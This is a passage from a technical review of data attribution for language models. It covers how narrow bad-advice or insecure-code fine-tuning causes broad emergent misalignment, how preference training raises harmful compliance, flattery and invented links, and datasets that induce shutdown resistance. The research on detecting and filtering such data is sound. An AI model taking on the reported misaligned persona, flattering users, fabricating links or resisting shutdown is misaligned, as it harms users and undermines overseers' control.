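A simpler explanation for the selection advantage is that the scores find questions similar to those in the test. Abstaining in response to a question about an unknowable future event probably teaches a model more about unanswerable questions than abstaining in response to a coding problem. Three findings support this explanation:

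- Examples from both ends of the ranking were more closely associated with unanswerable questions than the rest of the data, according to a probe of the model's activations.
- Choosing examples by the absolute size of their scores worked about as well as using the signed scores, so it mattered little whether an example supposedly helped or harmed abstention.
- The ranking from OLMo 2 1B generally beat random selection in the other three models too. This would be expected if the ranking reflected the content of the questions more than the details of one model's training.

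However, similarity as measured by the probe does not fully explain the effect. When the researchers selected examples with the probe instead, rewriting them toward abstention had a much smaller effect, probably because many of them already contained abstentions, which left little to change. In OLMo 2 1B, influence scores also produced stronger and more lasting effects than TRAK, gradient similarity or the training loss, most of which did little better than random selection.

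The gains were also concentrated on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the query. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often improved results less than rewriting random ones. The scores therefore help identify which examples should get new responses for a particular purpose.

Two comparisons would show how much of this effect requires influence scores. The first is to have a language model select questions that look unanswerable but have confident answers, then rewrite those answers. The probe could not make this selection because it did not separate questions that needed a new response from those that already had a suitable one. The second is to keep the original data unchanged and add 1,600 new unanswerable questions with abstentions. If that worked as well, the effect would come from the new demonstrations and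 not from the choice of which examples to replace.

A more direct approach is to score the replacement itself. The query's gradient and the Hessian stay the same, so the only extra calculation is the gradient of each rewritten response. Luo and colleagues did this to explain their results, after they had already selected which examples to rewrite. The predicted influence rose in every group and most for the lowest-scoring examples, which agrees with the measured changes in three of the four models. Ranking all 64,000 examples by score(z′) − score(z) would test a prediction about the change they made.

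## Bad-advice data and emergent misalignment

Attribution scores have worked better for grading harmful fine-tuning data than for finding the sources of ordinary chatbot habits. The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example becomes harmful in general.

### How narrow data cause broad harm

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for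 instance to teach a class. The harm therefore seems to depend on what a response implies about the assistant's intentions as well as on its content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, careers and car maintenance. They argue that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious persona because doing so lowers the training loss. The persona's other behaviors then become more likely too. Their evidence is a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call the "toxic persona". Pushing the activations in that direction made the original model misaligned, and pushing them the other way suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

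In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested whether some examples of bad advice contribute more than others to emergent misalignment. If all bad advice strengthens the same persona, any example could substitute for any other, and ranking them would be pointless. They used Wang and colleagues' datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples from each. In most experiments, they fine-tuned a small adapter on a version of OLMo 3 7B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

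### A measurement function built from graded answers

To measure misalignment, Paulo and colleagues asked each model 44 questions and collected 10 answers to each. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, graded every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and grades below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of the original model's answers were aligned. After fine-tuning on any of the three datasets, over 40% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was highest on safety questions, such as whether it is all right to scuba dive without training. These questions resemble the requests for advice in the training data.

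They used the same kind of graded answers to build the measurement function. For each question, it adds up the log-probabilities of the ten answers, each multiplied by a weight:

f = Σᵢ (r̄ − rᵢ) · log p(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is an answer, rᵢ is its grade and r̄ is the average grade for that question. Badly graded answers get positive weights, so a training example has a high score if it makes them more likely relative to the better ones. Suppose a question has four answers, and we compare two training examples:

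| Grade | Weight | Change in log-probability from example A | Change from example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 2 | +3 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 8 | −3 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −4 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Change in f | | 0 | +0.14 |

Example A makes all the answers more likely, perhaps because it teaches the model to write advice in English. Its effects cancel because the weights add up to zero. Example B shifts probability from the good answers to the bad ones. A score based on the loss for a single bad answer would not distinguish the two examples, since both make that answer more likely by the same amount.

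As in Quirke and colleagues' version, the weighting comes from reinforcement learning. The model's average grade on a question is Σ p(y)·r(y), summed over all possible answers. The slope of p(y) is p(y) times the slope of log p(y), so the slope of the average grade is

∇(average grade) = Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇log p(y)

Sampling answers from the model and averaging r·∇log p estimates this sum. Subtracting the question's average grade reduces noise, and it does not change the expected direction of the estimate because the probabilities always add up to 1. The measurement function approximates how misaligned the model's answers are on average, whereas the behavior rate also depends on which answers fall below the cutoff of 3. The retraining results were similar with other cutoffs and with the average grade.

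The same 44 questions were used for scoring and testing, so the scores might have been specific to those questions. But scores computed from only 22 of the questions worked about as well on the full set. Scores computed from one type of question, such as those about the model's worldview, also predicted misalignment on the other types.

### Removing a fifth of the data

Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the examples at a time and retrained, using 12 runs per condition. They compared the scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labeled all the bad advice unsafe, but the probabilities behind its labels still gave a ranking. The results for career advice were:

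| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Highest-scoring 20% | about 40% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The two score-based removals left models about 15 points apart, even though both deleted the same amount of bad advice. The scores also separated the examples on the other two datasets. EK-FAC was slightly better than gradient similarity, and ranking examples by length or training loss predicted almost nothing. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same made little difference.

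Each example still had a tiny effect. The highest-scoring fifth contains 1,180 examples, so a 5-point drop averages about 0.004 points per example. Deleting all of them would still leave the model badly misaligned.

### Training on selected examples

The differences were much larger when Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score, divided them into tenths and trained a model on each tenth. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the highest-scoring tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the lowest-scoring tenth lowered it by about 20. In between, the rate generally rose with the score, though not at every step. The scores were therefore informative throughout the dataset, not only at the extremes.

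Averaging can explain much of why selecting examples has a larger effect than removing them. Suppose the misalignment rate depends on the average strength of the training examples, and the ten groups are evenly spaced from 20 points above the average to 20 points below it. The top fifth is then 17.8 points above average, and training on it alone raises the rate by that much. Removing it leaves four times as many examples, which are on average 17.8/4 = 4.4 points below the overall average, so the rate should fall by 4.4 points, close to the measured drop of 5. The same calculation predicts a rise of 4.4 points from removing the bottom fifth, but the measured rise was almost 10, so the effects don't simply average.

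The amount of bad advice mattered surprisingly little. A random 5% of the dataset (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than all 5,900. Deleting a fifth of the data still leaves 16 times as many examples as that 5%, so the deletion almost certainly works by changing which kinds of bad advice the model trains on, rather than by reducing the amount. The data are about as redundant as they seemed to be for OLMo 3's chatbot habits, but the examples differ enough in how much misalignment they cause for the mix to matter.

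Low-scoring examples are still harmful. Training on 5% of the data produced misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on the examples selected, and even 20% is far above the original model's rate. A low score describes an example's effect when the model also trains on the rest of the dataset. If a group of examples would produce a 25% misalignment rate by itself, adding it to data that would produce 45% can lower the rate, just as adding a below-average number lowers an average.

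A small part of the data may be closer to harmless. When Paulo and colleagues trained repeatedly on the bottom 1%, for as many steps as the full dataset would take, misalignment barely increased. Training on the top 1% (59 examples) under the same conditions recovered most of the misalignment.

### What made examples influential

Many of the highest-scoring career examples give absurd advice with complete confidence. One advises an architect who wants to move into data analysis to focus on drawing more detailed blueprints. Another advises a person returning to work after three years to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. The lowest-scoring examples are milder, such as one that recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer who asked for an advanced one.

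Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, confidence, subtlety, potential harm and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with the attribution scores. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing by influence did, so an example's influence depended partly on something the ratings didn't measure.

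Wang and colleagues, however, found that subtly wrong advice made GPT-4o slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice. Their grading may partly explain this, because it counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those answers.

High-scoring examples may also teach the narrow task better. Models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth gave bad advice in the training domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) reports that broad misalignment appears more readily when a model has learned the target behavior more reliably. Some of the differences between examples may therefore reflect how well they teach bad advice rather than a special tendency to spread it to other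 subjects.

### Detection accuracy and the effect of filtering

WildGuard may have done poorly on pure bad advice just because it was built to separate harmful text from harmless text, not to grade harmful text. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a mixture of half bad and half good advice. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one (0.5 for a random ranking, 1 for a perfect one). WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171.

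Yet EK-FAC was at least as useful as WildGuard for filtering. Models trained on only the 20% of examples that either method ranked safest showed no misalignment. When the 20% ranked most harmful were removed instead, everything WildGuard removed was bad advice, compared with 96% of what EK-FAC removed, but the models trained after EK-FAC's removal were slightly less misaligned.

The AUC depends only on whether bad examples rank above good ones. A method that put all the bad examples first, in random order, would have an AUC of 1. But removing the top 20% of its ranking would delete a random 40% of the bad advice and could leave the strongest examples in place. EK-FAC's mistakes mattered little here because they were rare at the ends of its ranking, and because the bad advice it removed was more influential.

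If a developer can delete all the harmful data, detecting it accurately should matter more than grading it. In Rosser and Lee's risky-finance test, which was of this kind, filtering with a language-model judge eliminated the misalignment, while filtering with EK-FAC barely beat random removal. Leaving some bad data in can still cause harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, although insecure code had to make up 75% of its dataset to have that effect.

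### Scores from other models

Scores computed on one model might save work if they also applied to other models. Paulo and colleagues first repeated the removal test with gradient similarity on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every model, removing the highest-scoring fifth of examples led to less misalignment than removing the lowest-scoring fifth. The gap was often smaller than for OLMo 3, but for most models it was larger than the gap from WildGuard's ranking.

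Rankings of the examples by importance did not match closely across models. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, while some correlations for career and education advice were negative. Fine-tuning runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, far higher than the near-zero correlations that Lee and colleagues found for individual blocks of text.

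Retraining OLMo 3 on data chosen using other models' scores still moved misalignment in the predicted direction, but usually by less than using its own scores did. The same was true for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores did not clearly transfer better within a model family than between families. Another model's scores can therefore help somewhat in choosing data, but the most influential examples depend partly on the model being trained.

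### Scoring against an internal direction

Instead of grading answers, researchers can measure a trait inside the model. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues start with a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". They replace the usual measurement function with

f = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the model's activation on a test text x. The influence function then estimates how reweighting a training example would change the strength of the trait, instead of how it would change the probability of particular words.

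One test text was a model's answer that described violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. An ordinary influence function linked it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. The new method linked it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which came mostly from the harmful half of the data.

The method still requires the gradient of every training example. Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores by leaving out parts of the calculation:

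- **Projection Difference** is v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]. It drops the Hessian and the other terms that link changes in parameters to changes in activations. What remains is how much further the training response lies in the direction of the trait than what the model would have written anyway.
- **Vector Filter** is v · a(training response). It also drops the comparison with the model's own response, so the model doesn't have to write one.

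If the training response and the model's own response both have a value of 5 along the direction, Vector Filter gives a score of 5 and Projection Difference gives 0. Training on that response would probably teach the model little of the trait, because its own response already has the same value.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with an ordinary influence function, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. The times for the first two, which are gradient methods, leave out computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference between them and the other two is larger.

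### Retraining on the selected data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each an even mix of harmless and harmful examples. The harmful halves were extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school math problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture and had a judge rate, from 0 to 100, how evil the model's answers were.

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the evil ratings, and the new method worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often produced a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an average rating of about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected examples. These ratings measure intensity, not the percentage of answers that were evil.

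Part of that tenfold increase may come from removing harmless code. Half of the full dataset was secure code, and Wang and colleagues needed more than half of the code to be insecure to make GPT-4o misaligned. Any method that found mostly insecure examples might therefore have raised the rating. The increase is good evidence that the scores can find harmful data, but weaker evidence that they can rank harmful examples by their effect. Paulo and colleagues' main experiments avoid this ambiguity because all of their examples were harmful.

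The scores that require little compute worked well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable for the math mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. Projection Difference did better there but was still less reliable than influence functions. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), Projection Difference was the best method on the opinion and medical datasets.

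In a test on ordinary data, Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a model without chatbot training, on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil rating of 0.8. The ratings were low throughout, and the reduction was 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

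### Documents that activate a trait without teaching it

A text can strongly activate a harmful direction without making a model harmful. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of pretraining text behind misaligned personas. They began with directions that caused misalignment when added to a model's activations. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one such direction produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

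They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated these directions, a method similar to Vector Filter. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. For 21 of the 23 directions tested, fine-tuning on the top 1,000 pages for a direction made the model activate that direction more, so the ranking predicted the effect of training by this internal measure.

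Training on the top pages produced little misalignment. For three of the directions, Vetter and colleagues filtered these pages, added a matching user request to each and removed web clutter. The highest misalignment rate after training on them was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and responses based on the same pages. Training Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these examples made 10.4% of its answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent.

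The content of the pages contributed to the misalignment. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests and responses from random web pages instead, only 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned. But the original human-written text was not enough to cause coherent misalignment, even when the researchers arranged it as a conversation. The synthetic responses may have worked because they were structured as an assistant's answers or because a language model chose the wording. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

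## Predicting the effects of preference training

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a chatbot on preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by minimizing

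loss = −log σ(β · Δ), where Δ = log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)]

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the same probability before DPO, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the grammar experiments, and β is a constant that controls how far the model moves. Δ is zero at the start and grows as the model shifts toward the chosen response. Anything the two responses share mostly cancels, so the model learns from their differences, including differences that nobody meant to reward.

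Two linked studies from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used those differences to trace or forecast what DPO does to a model. The studies had more success than most of the SFT experiments, though not with every behavior.

### Tracing a behavior to preference pairs

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, first released in February 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction. It refused those requests without the instruction, and before DPO it refused them either way.

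Xiao and Aranguri scored the training pairs in three steps:

1. Take a prompt that the models before and after DPO answer differently. Run both answers through the earlier model, average its activations over each answer, and subtract the earlier model's answer from the later model's. The average of these differences over 150 prompts is the behavior vector.
2. Run both responses of a training pair through the same model, and subtract the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's.
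3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A pair scores high if its chosen response differs from its rejected one in the same way that the model's answers changed during DPO. In the five highest-scoring pairs, with scores of 0.57 to 0.59, the chosen response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the reverse was true. The score is a cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors, so it does not predict how much a pair changes the model.

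They then altered the 378,000 training pairs and repeated DPO. They measured the harmful response rate on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses to each.

| Change to the training pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

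The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the data. Xiao and Aranguri plotted a random-removal baseline next to these results but gave no figure for it, so it is hard to say exactly how much better it was to select the pairs than to remove them at random. Filtering had no noticeable effect on math or instruction following, while swapping slightly lowered math scores. Both methods slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

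They also ranked the pairs by gradient similarity and by a language model's rating of how much more toxic the chosen response was. Of the three methods, activation scores worked best for removing 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives worked better for removing 3,000, the smallest number tested. Once the behavior vector was ready, scoring the dataset with activations took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient method.

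In theory, swapping a pair's labels should have about twice the effect of removing the pair, because swapping removes the pair's gradient and adds an equal one in the opposite direction. The factor for switching a label in a classifier, 1/(1 − p), also equals 2 at the start of DPO, where p = σ(0) = 0.5. Twice 63% is more than 100%, so the effects of swapping could not have been additive over this range.

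The 84% reduction is probably partly due to the amount of data removed. Twenty language models wrote the responses. If they had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, more than four times the 30,000.

### Pairs that push in opposite directions

Activation-based scores failed on most of OLMo 3's broad chatbot habits. One likely reason for the better result here is that DPO itself introduced the behavior, so the model had not already learned it from earlier data. Another is that preference pairs can have opposing effects on the model.

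Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs. In 26,000 of them only the chosen response has a certain trait, in 24,000 only the rejected response has it, and in the rest the two responses don't differ. If every pair pushes equally hard, the net push toward the trait is worth 2,000 pairs:

| Pairs removed | Net push toward the trait |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| 2,000 at random | 1,960 |
| 2,000 that favor the trait | 0 |
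| 8,000 that favor the trait | −6,000 |

Removing 2% of the preference data is enough to cancel the push toward a habit, provided the attribution scores have the right sign. In an SFT dataset where nearly every response supports the habit, there is no opposing push, and nearly all of the remaining 98% still supports the habit after the same removal.

Xiao and Aranguri found some evidence of such a mixture. When they clustered a random sample of training pairs by their similarity to test prompts, one cluster contained pairs that favored complying with harmful requests and another contained pairs that favored refusing. The model had become more compliant on the prompts in both clusters.

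### Forecasting changes before training

Xiao and Aranguri's score requires a model already trained with DPO. In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* announced a method that forecasts the effects of a preference dataset before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the OLMo 3 training data, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on Dolci's SFT data. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case about 65,000. Many such features correspond to recognizable concepts. Because a single behavior can involve many features, the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

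For each pair and each cluster, they calculated

u = (features active only in the chosen response − features active only in the rejected response) / (features in the cluster)

A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens. If a cluster has ten features, and two are active only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, u is (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1. The pairs were then divided into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, and the average u inside each group was compared with the average outside it. A positive difference predicts that DPO will strengthen the cluster's concept in responses of that kind.

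To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO, collected answers to Dolci prompts from the models before and after training, and measured how the features in those answers changed. The R² between the predicted and observed changes was 0.9, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

A second version of the method starts from a type of prompt, such as speculative physics questions, and forecasts how responses to it will change, with an R² of 0.58. These types of prompt often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

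### What an R² of 0.9 measures

Bhalla and colleagues say the check compares the order of the predicted and observed changes, but they plot the sizes of those changes. The R² appears to measure how well a straight line fits that plot. If so, it depends on the relative sizes of the changes as well as their order, but not on their absolute size.

Suppose the predicted changes are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the observed changes are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. A fitted line gives an R² of 1. Without fitting a line, the predictions give an R² of −80, because every predicted change is ten times too large. The forecast is also computed from the data and the model before DPO, so it would be the same whether DPO ran for one pass or five. Using it to estimate the size of the changes would require results from at least one comparable training run.

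Some of the agreement is expected because DPO makes a model's responses more like the chosen ones and less like the rejected ones, and the researchers tested the model on prompts from the same dataset. The features also describe what the model writes, which is closer to behavior than the log-probability of one fixed text. But an increase in a feature's activity does not imply a particular change in the behavior rate.

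The researchers therefore tested several forecasts about specific behaviors, mostly with benchmarks or a language-model judge. As predicted, DPO made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, to flatter people who asked speculative physics questions, and to add links to answers on sensitive topics. Nearly all of the links were invented. General sycophancy tests had shown little change, so the forecast about flattery helped the researchers find a problem that was hidden in the average. But they chose these cases as some of the most interesting, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts are right.

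### Removing the pairs behind a forecast

The R² concerns averages over groups of pairs and says nothing about the effect of removing any single pair. To reduce the harm from DPO, the researchers ranked pairs by how much more the rejected response resembled a refusal than the chosen one did, again using activations. They then removed the top 5% and repeated DPO. The table shows the average rate of harmful responses on a set of safety benchmarks:

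| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without the 5% | After DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Filtering reversed the whole increase in all four models, and in three of them the rate ended well below its level before DPO. The comparison has no random-removal baseline, but removing a random 5% would be unlikely to bring the rate below that level.

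Reward shaping keeps all the pairs but changes how much the model learns from each. It replaces β · Δ in the loss with β · Δ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ measure how much the chosen and rejected responses resemble refusals. The gradient then weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the new sum. With λ = −2, a pair whose chosen response is one unit less like a refusal than its rejected one starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, while the opposite pair starts with 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that favor compliance and more from pairs that favor refusal. The method also lowered Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 98.8% to 84.4%.

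Filtering was much less effective for behaviors tied to particular prompts. Each test in the next table used 100 prompts:

| Behavior in Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark a question came from | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Links in answers on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Elements of an odd genre of fan fiction (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

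For links, the filter removed pairs whose chosen response contained a web address. For the other two behaviors, it removed the cluster of pairs flagged in the forecast. The forecasts were right about the direction of all three changes, but removing those pairs did little to prevent the changes. For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned from those examples.

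### Why whole datasets are easier to forecast

A forecast for a whole dataset can detect an effect that is too small to see in a single pair, because averaging reduces the variation between pairs. In the example with 100,000 pairs, the average push per pair is 0.02 and the standard deviation between pairs is about 0.71, so you can tell almost nothing about the direction of the overall effect from one pair. The direction is clear from the average over all the pairs, which has a standard error of 0.002.

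Researchers can also use such small differences deliberately. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe an earlier method that picks preference pairs slightly correlated with a concept. Together, these pairs have a large effect on the model.

Redundancy, which can hide the effect of removing pairs, is also less of a problem for these forecasts. They compare the model before and after training on all the pairs, so unlike predictions about removal, they don't require knowing which pairs could replace one another.

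### Outside checks

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it is building its forecasting method into Silico, a platform it sells to model developers. The model, the preference data and the training recipe are public, but no independent replication of the R² of 0.9 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In September, Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo and Dolci, published an account of the work that quotes Goodfire's researchers and reports no new experiments. *Concept Influence* supports the broader idea that simple activation scores can compete with influence functions, but it did not test these forecasts, and one of its authors, Matthew Kowal, also worked on *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

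Ye and colleagues built a harder test from 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets, most of which look fairly ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. They asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick a behavior that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time because many datasets caused several behaviors. When only the behavior each dataset was built to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

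Ye and colleagues list Goodfire's work among the methods that aim to predict such effects, but they tested only forecasts from people and language models. Goodfire's method would need some adaptation to work on their datasets, which each contain about 150 single responses instead of preference pairs. When Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, some of the datasets did not produce their side effect again, which limits how accurate any forecast of a single training run can be.

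## How to calibrate a score against a change in behavior

An attribution score has no natural scale. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, added copies of benchmark math problems to a small model's training data and scored the data with two methods. LoGRA, which uses compressed gradients, gave a leaked problem's own training copy a score of 4,624. STRIDE, their own method, gave it 1.00. Neither number tells a developer how much the model's accuracy would fall without the copy. To find that out, someone has to remove data, retrain, and compare the measured changes with the predicted ones:

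1. Choose a behavior rate to measure and the smallest change in it that would matter.
2. Retrain on the unchanged data with several random seeds to measure training noise.
3. Remove high-scoring, low-scoring and random examples in sets of several sizes, and retrain after each removal.
4. Plot the measured changes against the predicted ones and fit a straight line.
5. Use the line to forecast removals that played no part in the fit, and check the forecasts by retraining.

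*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behavior of models for tabular data, uses much of this design. It compares the effects of removing top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random sets of the same size, using the same random seeds in each condition.

### Choosing a change that matters

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users in 45% of its answers. Its developer might decide that a drop of less than 3 percentage points would not justify removing training data. Setting this threshold before retraining keeps the developer from accepting any drop, however small, as enough.

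The choice of unit can also determine whether an effect appears to shrink or grow during training. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, the typical effect of deleting 1% of the data shrank by a factor of 44 between the earliest and latest stages of training. But the loss shrank by a factor of about 600, so the effect as a share of the remaining loss grew from 0.08% to about 1.1%.

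A threshold also lets researchers show that a removal had no important effect. With a threshold of 3 points, the whole confidence interval for the change must lie between −3 and 3. A wide interval that includes zero but extends past these limits doesn't rule out an important effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and includes changes with a known effect to confirm that the test can detect them.

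### How many responses a test needs

If a model shows a behavior with probability p, the rate measured over n independent responses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 45%, 100 responses give a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 7 points, so it must be about 14 points (1.96 standard errors) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a 100-question test like Rosser and Lee's, a removal that lowered the rate of a behavior from 45% to 35% would produce a significant difference only about 30% of the time with one run per condition.

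*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* collected 440 responses from each model, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. A 5-point drop between two single runs is only 1.5 standard errors of the difference. With twelve runs per condition, that standard error falls to about 1 point, so the same drop is more than 5 standard errors if all the responses are independent.

Researchers can work out the number of responses in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs about

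n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent responses. From a rate of 45%, this comes to about 1,530 responses for a 5-point drop, 4,300 for a 3-point drop and 38,800 for a 1-point drop. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, describes a calculator of this kind. The library also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matter here. Seven habits, four scoring methods and two removal sizes make 56 comparisons, and about three of them would look significant by chance if no removal did anything.

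### Shared questions and random seeds

Responses are rarely independent. The 440 responses in the bad-advice experiments came from 44 questions with 10 responses each, and responses to the same question tend to be alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that account for such clusters. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

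Suppose differences between questions account for 30% of the variance between responses. If the claim is about questions of this kind in general and not just these 44, the standard error of one model's rate is then 4.6 points instead of 2.4. Comparing the two models question by question cancels much of the extra error, because a question that draws bad answers from one model usually draws them from the other.

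Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a coding test with 164 questions. Two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if their answers aren't paired by question. Pairing them and averaging several answers per question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

The choice of random seed adds further error. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same harmless data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of 440 harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training runs differing only in seed varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested.

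The next table shows how these errors combine for a rate of 45% and 440 responses per run. It assumes that seeds shift the rate with a standard deviation of 4 points and that the two conditions' question-by-question rates are correlated at 0.9.

| Errors included | Standard error of the difference, one run each | Twelve runs each | A 5-point drop over twelve runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent responses only | 3.4 points | 1.0 | 5.2 standard errors |
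| Seeds added | 6.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Shared questions added | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Both added | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

More runs reduce the error from seeds, but only more questions reduce the error from the choice of questions. With both errors included, a 5-point drop no longer passes the usual significance test, even with twelve runs. The 15-point gap between removing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths of the bad advice would still pass easily.

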